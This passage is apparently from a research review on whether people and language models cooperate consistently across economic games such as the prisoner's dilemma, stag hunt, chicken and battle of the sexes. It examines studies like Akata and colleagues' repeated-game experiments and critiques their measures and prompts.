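- In the public goods game, members of a group pay into a fund, which grows and is then shared equally.

The participants also played games in which they could punish others. Peysakhovich and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many measures. The four cooperative decisions grouped under one factor and the punishment decisions under another.

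Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, had the same people play five games, including two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game and a dictator game. They left several months between any two games so that people would be less likely to repeat a choice from memory, and still found "strong consistency" across the games. In a much smaller study of 67 people, Brocklebank, Lewis and Bates (2011), in *Personality predicts social preferences*, found that choices in 12 games, together with players' expectations of others, reflected a single dimension of concern for other people's payoffs. When the participants played again two weeks later, their choices correlated at 0.84 with their earlier ones.

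*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) cites typical correlations of about 0.40 between people's behaviour in different games, and of 0.70 to 0.80 when they play the same game again. A correlation of 0.40 means that differences in one game account for about 16% of the variation in another. The figure is low partly because of noise, since people vary somewhat even when they repeat the same game. The usual correction for noise would raise it to between 0.50 and 0.57. That is a substantial relationship, but most of the variation in each game would still be unexplained by the other.

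Much of the dispute over how consistent people are across games seems to be about whether a figure of about 0.40 is a lot. In *Cooperation in mixed-motive games*, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and van Hiel (2015) questioned whether all games with partly conflicting interests bring out the same conflict between selfishness and concern for others. *The underlying motives of different mixed-motive games* (2015), a follow-up article, describes their finding as "limited consistency". Yet Thielmann and colleagues cite this work and the study by Yamagishi and colleagues as evidence for the 0.40 figure.

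People can also be consistent on average while contradicting themselves in particular cases. In *Cooperation in public goods games*, Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019) had people respond to what others had already done in two kinds of task with matching incentives. A person's average cooperation in one task helped predict their average in the other, but 28% of responses were clear preference reversals between the two. Mullett and colleagues still regard concern for others as an individual trait, much like risk aversion.

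McAuliffe and colleagues tested whether such correlations reflect a broad trait or only features that laboratory games share, such as free money and anonymous strangers. They had 276 people play six rounds in each of three roles: dictator, sender in the trust game, and the trust-game partner who returns money. A single factor fitted the choices badly, so the researchers needed three, one for each role. These factors correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.63, close to the corrected figure above.

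The behavior common to the three roles correlated with altruism, trust and trustworthiness, as reported by participants and people who knew them, but only at 0.14 to 0.33. When 200 participants played again at least a week later, most of these correlations were not statistically significant. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience with the games changes what the games measure. If so, a person's first few choices may be the best evidence of a general disposition, and longer testing may not help.

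Personality questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching people play. Thielmann and colleagues combined 770 studies covering 51 personality traits and found that the traits' average correlations with behaviour in the games ranged only from −0.18 to 0.26.

### Games in which helping is costly

The evidence for a general trait comes from a fairly narrow set of games. The meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues covers six: the dictator game, trust game, prisoner's dilemma, public goods game, ultimatum game (one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing) and commons dilemma (a group draws on a shared resource that slowly recovers). It leaves out coordination games, where the players' interests largely agree.

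In most of these games, helping others lowers the helper's own payoff. A player who gives away $3 in the dictator game or sends back $3 in the trust game has $3 less. Contributing to a public good or cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma raises the group's total but lowers the player's own payoff. People who put more weight on others' payoffs should therefore give more in all of these games, so one would expect moderate correlations between them.

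The stag hunt and chicken don't have this structure, since cooperating in them can be the selfish choice. So we can't infer from the correlation of 0.40 how well behaviour in one of these games predicts behaviour in the other. Of the six games, the trust game is perhaps the closest to a stag hunt for the sender, who gains by sending money if the partner returns enough of it.

Thielmann and colleagues argue that the choice of games matters so much because a trait can affect behaviour only if the situation gives it an opportunity to. Concern for others can affect what a player does when the player could gain at someone else's expense, and beliefs about others can when the player's payoff depends on a choice not yet known. Most of their six games let a player exploit someone, but only some involve uncertainty about what the other player will do. On this view, a person with a stable character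 can still behave very differently from game to game.

The Barcelona experiment is compatible with a general trait of this kind, which would produce differences like that between the trustful, who cooperate in every game, and the envious, who cooperate almost only in harmony. But the trait doesn't capture the difference between optimists and pessimists, who together make up 41% of people. Describing them takes at least one more number, such as the cooperation rate in the stag hunt minus the rate in chicken. Even two numbers would leave out battle of the sexes, where repeated play adds the question of whether people take turns.

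People are therefore a modest standard of consistency for language models, which other researchers have since tested on the same grid of payoffs. A model that often cooperates in the stag hunt but rarely in chicken would be behaving much like the human optimists, who made up about one in five of the people at the fair.

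## Language models on grids of one-shot games

The Barcelona grid works well for testing language models because a researcher can keep the prompt the same and change only the payoffs. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) did this with three small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Mistral 7B from Mistral AI and Qwen2.5 7B from Alibaba. The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

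On this grid, the temptation to defect (T − R) and the risk of cooperating (P − S) each range from −5 to 5. Every value of one occurs with every value of the other, so it is possible to tell which of the two a model responds to.

### Three small models on the human grid

Each model played each of the 121 matrices 20 times, with no memory of earlier plays. The researchers called the actions A and B, randomised which letter meant cooperating, and offered €10 per point. They gave the models no personality or background. The table compares the models' cooperation rates with those of people and with equilibrium rates for selfish players.

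| | Average cooperation | Error against people | Correlation with people | Error against equilibrium | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 40.2% | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 72.2% | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 56.8% | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| People | 48.0% | – | – | 0.096 | 0.78 |
| Equilibrium | 50.0% | 0.096 | 0.78 | – | – |

The error is the mean squared difference between two sets of rates. Llama's error of 0.031 against people corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 percentage points per matrix, and Mistral's 0.091 to about 30 points. (The human average is a point below the 49% in the previous section, probably because this one averages over matrices instead of over choices.)

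Some of these gaps are due to chance. With only 20 plays, a model's rate in a single matrix has a standard error of up to 11 points. The human rates are noisy too, since each is based on about 69 choices. Together, these two sources of noise could account for as much as half of Llama's error. The results for a whole game are much more precise, because each of the four games has 25 matrices and therefore 500 plays per model.

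The averages show little of how the models differ. Llama cooperates often when S is at least T, which is the rule that the "envious" people in Barcelona followed, and clearly less when T exceeds R. It therefore responds both to temptation and to whether cooperating could leave it with fewer points than its partner. The second response is rather surprising, because Llama was told in the prompt that differences in points had no effect on the prize.

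Mistral's grid has one main boundary, at T = R. Mistral cooperates often overall, but less when T exceeds R and there is a temptation to defect. Cera Palatsi and colleagues liken this to the human optimists, but that description fits less well, because a perfect optimist never cooperates when T exceeds R and Mistral often does. Even if Mistral cooperated every time in the 66 matrices where T is at most R, it would have to cooperate 39% of the time in the other 55 to reach its average of 72%.

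Llama's choices resemble people's average choices. In Barcelona, that average combined groups of people who followed very different rules, and few individuals behaved like it. Each of Llama's plays was a separate conversation, so there are no individual players to sort into types. Matching the average therefore can't show whether a single Llama agent would be as consistent as a person from one game to the next.

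### Getting an answer out of the models

These results depend heavily on how the researchers obtained the answers. They tried four methods, each more elaborate than the one before:

- In simple extraction, the model reads the rules and replies with one letter.
- In double extraction, it writes a long answer, and Qwen then picks out the choice.
- Multi-step extraction adds an instruction to group the four outcomes by the model's own action and compare the payoffs within each group.
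- The logical verifier adds a check. Qwen judges whether the long answer contains errors, and if it does, the model plays again.

With simple extraction, Llama's choices looked almost random across the grid. It cooperated more in the harmony game when it gave long answers, and the multi-step instruction made the boundaries at S = T and T = R visible. Its grid closely resembled the human one only with the verifier. Mistral's choices showed no clear pattern until the multi-step stage, while Qwen's showed one even in one-letter answers. An experimenter who accepted only one-letter answers could have concluded that Llama ignores payoffs.

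There is good reason to prefer the long answers, because a model with room to reason is probably more like one in ordinary use. The verifier is harder to justify in a measure of disposition, because it discards some of what the model would have done.

The researchers also chose the wording of the multi-step instruction and the verifier by seeing which versions produced the most cooperation where S is at least T. They used this criterion because in those matrices a player never loses points by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But a jump in cooperation at S = T is also one of the most visible features of the human grid, so some of Llama's likeness to people comes from this tuning. The tuning used only 21 of the 121 matrices, and it doesn't explain why Llama cooperates less when T exceeds R.

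The verifier may also favour equilibrium play. Its instructions contain three examples of good reasoning. Two end in cooperation where cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does, and one ends in defection in a prisoner's dilemma. None has the payoffs of a stag hunt or chicken. When no answer to a matrix passed the verifier's check, the researchers turned the check off for that matrix. Up to a quarter of the answers to a given matrix were accepted unchecked, mostly in the chicken corner of the grid, where S and T are both high, so the results there are the least certain.

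### What a match with equilibrium means

Qwen's correlation of 0.93 with equilibrium depends on how one picks an equilibrium when a game has several, which limits it as evidence of strategic reasoning. Cera Palatsi and colleagues picked equilibria using a simulation from evolutionary game theory, in which a population starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and whichever action earns more spreads. Everyone ends up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the harmony game, while chicken settles at a stable mixture of the two actions. In the stag hunt, the population ends in full cooperation if T < S + 5 and in full defection if T > S + 5, which is the condition for risk dominance from the first section.

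A much simpler rule produces almost the same grid. The player averages the two possible payoffs of each action, as if the partner were equally likely to cooperate or defect, and takes the action with the higher average. It cooperates when R + S > T + P, which with R = 10 and P = 5 is again T < S + 5. The rule agrees with the simulation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and harmony, and differs only in chicken, where it usually picks one action outright and the simulation gives a mixture.

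Over the whole grid, the error between this rule and the equilibrium rates is about 0.02, smaller than Qwen's 0.036. Qwen could therefore get as close to equilibrium as it does without working out what its partner will do. The multi-step instruction to compare payoffs action by action may encourage this shortcut, though Qwen's pattern was already clear without it.

Chicken could separate the two explanations. The equilibrium cooperation rate is 1/6 when S = 6 and T = 15, 5/6 when S = 10 and T = 11, and in between for many other matrices. As the payoffs change, a model that follows equilibrium should move gradually between these rates, while one that averages payoffs should jump from never cooperating to always cooperating. The 20 plays of any one matrix are too few to show this difference, but the 500 plays across all the chicken matrices should be enough.

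### Beyond the human grid

The researchers then had Llama play 441 matrices, with S and T each ranging from 0 to 20. It still cooperated at high rates whenever S was at least T, regardless of R and P, except when S and T were both close to zero. The researchers have registered a plan to test these predictions on people.

When S > T > R > P, as in part of the larger grid, the game is battle of the sexes, which the first section called the "hero game". "Cooperating" in this game means insisting on one's own favourite. If S = 20 and T = 15, two players who both cooperate get 10 each, but if only one cooperates, that player gets 20 and the other gets 15. Cooperating often in these matrices would raise Llama's average cooperation rate without making it a better partner.

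### GPT-4's two groups

Before anyone ran the full grid on a model, Lorè and Heydari tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 on a single matrix for each of the four games. All four matrices used the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2 in different orders. They set each game in five contexts: a summit between two countries, a meeting between two chief executives, talks between industry leaders on environmental policy, a choice of project by two colleagues hoping for promotion, and a conversation between friends. They ran each pairing of game and context 300 times, for 6,000 choices per model.

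In most contexts, GPT-4 cooperated in the stag hunt and harmony, where R exceeds T, and defected in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, where T exceeds R. Mistral's choices also divided at T = R. Lorè and Heydari concluded that GPT-4 applied a crude threshold and did not recognise what was distinctive about each game. When they asked it to explain its choice in a stag hunt, it cooperated but called the game a classic prisoner's dilemma.

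The payoffs leave other explanations open, however:

| Game | Temptation (T − R) | Risk of cooperating (P − S) | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting | GPT-4's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.5 | Defect |
| Chicken | 5 | −1 | 4 | 6 | Defect |
| Stag hunt | −5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Cooperate |
| Harmony | −5 | −1 | 6.5 | 3.5 | Cooperate |

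Temptation differs by 10 points between the two groups, but the risk of cooperating varies by at most 2, so any player that weighs both would respond mainly to temptation here. The rule of averaging payoffs also matches GPT-4's choice in every row, as does ordinary self-interest if the player thinks its partner is more than 17% likely to cooperate.

The 300 runs per combination establish GPT-4's rates in these four matrices very precisely, but more runs of the same matrices couldn't distinguish between the explanations. Doing so would require a game with a small temptation and a large risk, like many on the Barcelona grid. GPT-4's grouping might also have earned it a low score against a copy of itself, because two players that both drive on in this version of chicken get 2 points each, while the highest possible combined score is 13.

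LLaMA-2 was less decisive than GPT-4 but distinguished more finely between the games. In three of the five contexts, its cooperation rate was different in every game, lowest in the prisoner's dilemma and highest in harmony, so it must have responded to the small change in risk as well as to temptation. It also defected in harmony more often than GPT-4 did, which suggests that it sometimes misread the payoffs. GPT-3.5 defected most of the time in all four games. In explaining one defection in harmony, it described 2 points as more than 3.

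The context also affected the models' choices. To measure this effect, Lorè and Heydari fitted a statistical model to each language model's choices and calculated how much each game and each context improved the predictions. On average, the game mattered about three times as much as the context for GPT-4 and slightly more for LLaMA-2. For GPT-3.5, the context mattered about three times as much as the game.

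Friendship had by far the strongest effect of any context. GPT-4 cooperated with a friend in practically every run, whatever the game. But the friendship prompt also instructs the model to choose what is best for the friendship and fits its own values, while the chief executive prompt instructs it to seek the largest profit for its firm. In the terms of the second section, the friendship prompt encourages the model to put more weight on the partner's payoff. GPT-4 may have cooperated with friends simply because it was following that instruction.

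### Newer models in the stag hunt and chicken

The models that Kundu and colleagues tested in 2026 do not divide the games as GPT-4 did. Five of them played the stag hunt and chicken as well as the prisoner's dilemma: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. The table sets the rates from the second section, for prompts that did not mention similarity, beside the predictions of three simple accounts:

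| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids temptation: cooperates if R > T | Defects | Hunts stag | Drives on |
| Avoids risk: cooperates if S > P | Defects | Hunts hare | Swerves |
| Plays a symmetric equilibrium | Defects | Either | Swerves 90% of the time |
| Most of the models | Defect | Mostly hunt stag | Swerve about 90% of the time |

Equilibrium play best fits a swerving rate of 90%. Choosing the move with the higher average payoff fits less well, because a player who did that would swerve every time. In this version of chicken, both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Swerving therefore averages −0.5 and driving on averages −4.5. A player would find it hard to arrive at 90% without calculating the equilibrium or remembering it.

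The answer format helps explain why the figure is so exact. Kundu and colleagues had the models state a probability for each action rather than choose one, so a model could write down the equilibrium directly instead of producing it over many separate choices. They collected only ten answers per decision, which is enough to tell 0% from 90% but not to measure small differences between models.

The two studies used different payoffs for chicken, so their results don't show that newer models are more inclined to swerve than GPT-4. The equilibrium rate of swerving was 17% in the version GPT-4 played and 90% in the newer models' version, mainly because a crash is so much worse in the second. A model that followed the equilibrium perfectly would therefore look aggressive in one and cautious in the other. Because each study used only one chicken matrix, we can't tell how much of the difference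 comes from the models and how much from the payoffs. Running the newer models on the full grid would settle this.

The rates also depend on what a model expects of its partner. When the prompt said that the other player's decision-making was 0% similar to the model's own, Gemma went from usually swerving in chicken to never swerving, and Gemini's swerve rate fell to 70%. The models reasoned that a completely different partner would make the opposite choice, so it was safe to drive on. The same information made models less likely to hunt stag, since a player who hunts stag does badly if the other makes the opposite choice. Claude was an exception and still hunted stag at least half the time.

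### When the prompt supplies the character

Some experiments on several games assign the model a disposition before it plays. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken and harmony as either a "cooperative" or a "selfish" agent. The study is mainly about whether agents can coordinate by exchanging strings of numbers, but it includes a condition without communication, with 50 one-shot runs for each pairing of dispositions. Cooperation in harmony was high for every pairing. In chicken, it depended mostly on the assigned dispositions and fell sharply when either agent was selfish.

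The study by Buscemi and colleagues adds less about chicken than it seems to, because the payoffs it lists for that game are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 when both take the first action and 1 when both take the second, and they get 0 and 5 when their actions differ. Whether these numbers are rewards or penalties, one action dominates, and both players would be better off if neither took it. Unless the list contains a misprint, the study has two prisoner's dilemmas and no chicken game, and the low cooperation of selfish agents is unsurprising.

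Buscemi and colleagues used GPT-4o because earlier work had found it closest to game-theoretic expectations, and they excluded Claude and Mistral models, whose strategies were unstable in preliminary runs. This choice makes sense for a study of communication, which needs a predictable baseline, but it means that GPT-4o's good behaviour in the four games isn't evidence about language models in general.

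Personality descriptions can have an even larger effect. Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which are divided into "thinking" and "feeling" types, among other distinctions. In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the feeling types cooperated 76% of the time and the thinking types 22%. Removing the record of earlier rounds barely changed the overall cooperation rate of 49%, so the agents were in effect playing a series of one-shot games. When Qiu removed the personalities and all information about the opponent's type, the choices became random.

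Qiu also ran the stag hunt and chicken, to test whether the pattern of connections in a network of agents affects those games as it does the prisoner's dilemma. It did, and agents in regular networks, where each has the same number of neighbours, did better than agents in random ones. The experiment leaves open whether the personalities that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, such as feeling types, also hunt stag in the stag hunt and swerve in chicken. Even if they do, the consistency would come from the personality description in the prompt.

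### Finding the equilibria of all 144 types

A model may behave differently in two games because it understands one of them better. *TMGBench*, Wang and colleagues' test from the first section, gives some idea of how likely this is. It measures how often a model names exactly the right set of equilibria, not counting those with randomised strategies. The table shows the accuracy of several models when they answered directly and when they reasoned in writing first.

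| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99% | 99% |

Naming one outcome at random would be right about 19% of the time, because 108 of the 144 types have exactly one such equilibrium. Llama 3.1 8B does hardly better. Yet its cooperation rates came closest to people's on the Barcelona grid, so a human-like pattern of choices evidently doesn't require being able to solve the games. Llama may make its choices by comparing a few payoffs, as people seem to.

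The older models were less accurate in games with two equilibria than in games with one. With written reasoning, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time in games with one equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma and harmony. Its accuracy fell to 54% in games with two, such as the stag hunt, chicken and battle of the sexes, and to 35% in games with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 89% of the time with one equilibrium but only 18% with two. For models of that generation, a contrast between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt may reflect the games' difficulty as much as the models' willingness to cooperate.

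Advice on how to reason can help in one kind of game and hurt in another. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to work through the choice from the other player's point of view, its accuracy rose from 72% to almost 100% in games with one equilibrium but fell from 71% to 47% in games with two. One player's dominant action determines the equilibrium in the single-equilibrium games, but when there are two equilibria, each player's best choice depends on the other's, and a model that reasons from one assumed choice may stop at the first equilibrium it finds.

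Wang and colleagues also checked whether swapping the two players in a game swapped the equilibria the models named, as it should. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often failed this check, especially in games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, where they tended to name a pair of opposite outcomes. Which pair they named depended on the game's position in the table. Changing the order in which the prompt mentioned the players made little difference.

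The reasoning models from 2025 have largely overcome this difficulty, at least when the game appears as a plain table of numbers. Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek's model find nearly all the equilibria in all 144 types. If such a model cooperates in one game and defects in another, misunderstanding the payoffs is no longer a likely reason. But a player that finds two equilibria still does not know which one its partner expects, and the two may need several rounds to settle on one.

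## Repeated play across 144 games, and the prisoner's dilemma result

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (preprint 2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), had models play nearly every type of game in the table of 144, for ten rounds at a time. The best-known finding is that models did well in the prisoner's dilemma and badly in games that require coordination. Doing well here meant earning points, so the finding doesn't show that models cooperate robustly in the prisoner's dilemma.

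The journal version covers GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. All are now several generations old, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models played.

### Rules, history, question

The researchers turned each payoff matrix into four sentences, one for each outcome. In each round, they gave a model these rules and a record of both players' earlier choices and points, told it that it would play ten rounds with the same player, and asked which option it chose. It replied with one letter. A program then added both players' choices to the record and sent the prompts for the next round.

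The prompts called the options J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect". The basic prompt also gave no explicit goal. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. They left out several smaller models that picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

Other researchers have since copied this format. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also tells the models there will be ten rounds and describes the payoffs in sentences rather than a matrix, on the grounds that this makes the results less dependent on formatting.

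### Six families of games

Akata and colleagues sorted the games into six families:

- In win–win games, one outcome is the best for both players. The stag hunt and harmony belong here.
- In the prisoner's dilemma family, the players end up at an equilibrium that is worse for both than another outcome.
- In unfair games, one player can always come out ahead by playing properly.
- Cyclic games have no equilibrium without randomising, so at least one player always wants to switch.
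- In biased games, the players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones, as in battle of the sexes.
- In second-best games, both players do better by settling for their second-best outcome.

Both versions of the study report 1,224 games, but that number fits only the preprint, which tested three models. Three models make nine ordered pairings, and nine pairings each playing 136 types of game make 1,224 games. The 162 cyclic games, for instance, come from nine pairings each playing the 18 types that have no equilibrium in Wang and colleagues' count. Five models make 25 pairings and would have needed 3,400 games. The journal version seems to have kept the old total after adding models.

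The table shows how many types each family has, worked out this way, and the models' scores. The highest possible score is 1.

| Family | Types | GPT-4 | davinci-003 | Claude 2 | davinci-002 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | 36 | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.915 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 0.871 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.731 |
| Unfair | 19 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.641 |
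| Cyclic | 18 | 0.806 | 0.793 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Biased | 44 | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.632 |
| Second-best | 12 | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.486 |
| All | 136 | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.697 |

GPT-4 came first in every family of games. Akata and colleagues do not report the stag hunt or chicken separately, so the study can't show whether a model that cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma also cooperated in those games.

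### How the score works

To score a model in one game, the researchers added up its points over the ten rounds and divided the total by the most it could have earned if both players had always done what was best for that model. This is the "own points" score from the second section, and it doesn't include the partner's points.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues studied in detail, T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. A player can earn at most 100 points over ten rounds, and scores are fractions of that maximum. Two players who always cooperate earn 80 points each and score 0.8. A player who always defects against a constant cooperator scores 1, while the cooperator scores 0. Two constant defectors each score 0.5. Averaged over one constant cooperator and one constant defector as partners, always defecting scores 0.75 and always cooperating scores 0.4.

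Comparing scores between families is also risky, because the highest score that both players can reach differs from family to family. The example matrices in the study use payoffs from 1 to 4. If all the games did, choosing at random would average 0.625 in every family, about what Llama 2 scored in the unfair, cyclic and biased games. In a win–win game, both players can score 1. In a second-best game, two players who settle for second best score 0.75 each, and GPT-4's average was slightly above that. That average is GPT-4's lowest in the table, but it may reflect the payoffs more than any weakness in its play.

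Only one of the 144 types, the prisoner's dilemma itself, gives both players a dominant action that leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The other six types in the prisoner's dilemma family are presumably those in which one player has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the other would rather match, as in a stag hunt. With payoffs from 1 to 4, players who always cooperated would average 0.86 over the seven types, and players who always defected would average 0.57. GPT-4's 0.871 is very close to the average for constant cooperation, but a player could also reach it by exploiting some partners and drawing with others. Telling which happened requires looking at the individual moves.

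### What GPT-4 did in the prisoner's dilemma

For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, the researchers added three simple programs to the five models. One always cooperated and one always defected. The third, "Defect Once", defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Akata and colleagues report the defection rate and the points for every pairing, including each player against a copy of itself, and these averages follow from their figures:

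| Player | Average defection rate | Average points (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 100% | 80 |
| Claude 2 | 88% | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 73 |
| davinci-003 | 46% | 63 |
| Defect Once | 10% | 54 |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 51 |
| davinci-002 | 0% | 51 |
| Always cooperates | 0% | 51 |

Defectors did best, partly because three of the eight players always cooperated and were easy to exploit. Although Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 played "generally better than all other agents", it finished behind Claude 2 and the program that always defected. It scored above the others' combined average of 61 points.

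GPT-4's cooperation depended on its partner. It cooperated in all ten rounds with the four partners that never defected on it: the constant cooperator, Llama 2, davinci-002 and a copy of itself. With the other four, it defected in 70% to 90% of rounds. After Defect Once defected in a single round, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds while its partner kept cooperating, and won 90 points to 10. The game against davinci-003 was similar, and GPT-4 won 83 points to 23.

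GPT-4 cooperated a good deal, but its cooperation doesn't explain why it outscored the more cooperative players. Llama 2 cooperated in every round and earned exactly as much as GPT-4 from the partners that never defected. GPT-4's whole lead over Llama 2 came from the other four partners, against which GPT-4 mostly defected.

"Grim trigger" is the strategy of cooperating until the first defection and then defecting forever. GPT-4 came close to it, though not in every game. It could have scored its 43 points against Claude 2 only by cooperating in two rounds in which Claude 2 defected, so it either retaliated late or went back to cooperating once.

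Llama 2 and davinci-002 are hard to call cooperative because they may only have been repeating the letter that labelled one option. They cooperated even with a partner that defected ten times in a row, and in battle of the sexes each kept choosing the same option, regardless of which player it favoured.

### Testing the refusal to forgive

To test whether GPT-4's refusal to forgive Defect Once depended on the prompt, the researchers changed the order of the options, the letters that stood for them, and the unit of payment (points, dollars or coins). They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games, and outcomes described in words instead of numbers. Across the combinations of letters and units, the two players cooperated together in at most 10% of rounds, except in two combinations that used coins. The refusal to forgive was evidently not due to one particular wording.

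Alternatively, GPT-4 may not have realised that its partner was willing to cooperate again. To check, the researchers told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, including the first. That earns 95 points against Defect Once instead of 90, so GPT-4 could evidently use the information. Yet it had cooperated throughout with the program that always cooperated, which it could have exploited just as safely. It seems to have exploited a partner only after the partner had defected or when told that the partner would keep cooperating.

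GPT-4 became more forgiving when it was told that other players sometimes make mistakes, as people had in earlier experiments. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), a preprint by Akata and colleagues, reports that after a defection, GPT-4 began cooperating again from round three. If it defected only in round two, it would have earned 74 points against Defect Once instead of 90, and its partner would have earned 74 instead of 10. GPT-4's unforgiving play had persisted through many changes of wording, but it changed when GPT-4 was given a plausible innocent explanation for the defection. It therefore looks more like a default interpretation of what a defection means than a fixed trait.

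### Is defecting simply correct?

GPT-4 was told that the game would last ten rounds. By the backward induction described in the first section, two self-interested players who both know this should defect in every round. Akata and colleagues acknowledge this and note that GPT-4's continual defection is the equilibrium policy. On this view, GPT-4 played correctly and should not be criticized as unforgiving.

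The argument justifies defecting, but GPT-4 didn't follow it. A player who did would defect against everyone from the first round, whereas GPT-4 opened by cooperating. It also cooperated in the tenth round with partners that had never defected, although defecting then would have earned it 2 extra points and its partner could not have retaliated. In further tests, GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. Akata and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked any mechanism for backward induction.

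Newer models have also mostly cooperated even when told when the game would end. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated in every round, and GPT-5 defected only in the last.

A better objection is that Defect Once never retaliates, so from the second round on, defecting is the most profitable reply to it however long the game lasts. A player who exploited this would make the same moves as one who held a grudge. A partner that defected once and then played tit for tat would separate the two explanations better, because permanent defection would then earn 5 points in most rounds and making peace could earn 8. The games in the study don't include such a partner.

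### Why other models of the period looked nicer

By contrast, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) concluded in *Nicer Than Humans* that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were at least as cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma as a typical human player. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The opponent was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 across games and ran each setting 100 times.

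Llama 2 almost always defected when the opponent cooperated less than 40% of the time, and switched to mostly cooperating when that figure passed 60% to 70%. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with hostile opponents and never reached full cooperation, even with an opponent that always cooperated. Llama 3 nearly always cooperated with the opponent that never defected, but cooperated less than 30% of the time with every other opponent.

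Fontana and colleagues measured how often a model cooperated, along with traits such as how readily it forgave, whereas Akata and colleagues measured points. Against a random opponent, a model that cooperates more earns fewer points, because the opponent doesn't respond to what the model does and so never rewards cooperation. If the opponent cooperates 80% of the time, a model averages 2.4 points a round by cooperating and 4.2 by defecting. Llama 2's generosity to such opponents made it look nice on Fontana and colleagues' measures, but would have scored poorly on Akata and colleagues' measure.

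The comparison with people is also looser than the title suggests. Fontana and colleagues took the human results from earlier experiments in which people played other people, who respond to each other's moves. Those experiments varied the payoffs and the chance of another round, whereas Fontana and colleagues varied how often a random opponent defected. People may well play differently against a random program.

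Both studies used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, but it behaved differently with a partner that always defected. It cooperated in all ten rounds in Akata and colleagues' study, whereas in Fontana and colleagues' it switched to steady defection after about five to ten rounds. Fontana and colleagues' prompt named the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", told the model to get as many points as possible in the long run, and asked for a reason for each choice. It also gave running totals but listed only the last ten rounds. When the researchers included the full history instead, Llama 2 began cooperating with the constant defector again, and did so in every round after about the fiftieth. They chose the ten-round memory because it produced defection, which they considered the only logical response.

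The two studies agree more closely about Llama 3 and GPT-4, although their conclusions differ. Fontana and colleagues found that grim trigger described Llama 3 best with every kind of opponent, and GPT-4 played much the same way. Against an opponent that randomly cooperates 90% of the time, a grim-trigger player meets its first defection after about ten rounds on average, then defects for the other 90. If its opponent never defects, it always cooperates.

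## Taking turns in battle of the sexes

In a single round of battle of the sexes, two players can at best match on one player's favourite. Over several rounds, they can take turns so that each gets its favourite half the time. Most tests of language models on the repeated game use the payoffs from the first section: 10 for matching on one's own favourite, 7 for matching on the partner's, and 0 for a mismatch.

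### What taking turns is worth

| How the two play | Rounds matched | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Both always choose the first player's favourite | 100% | 10 | 7 |
| The first always chooses its own favourite, the second alternates | 50% | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 4.25 | 4.25 |
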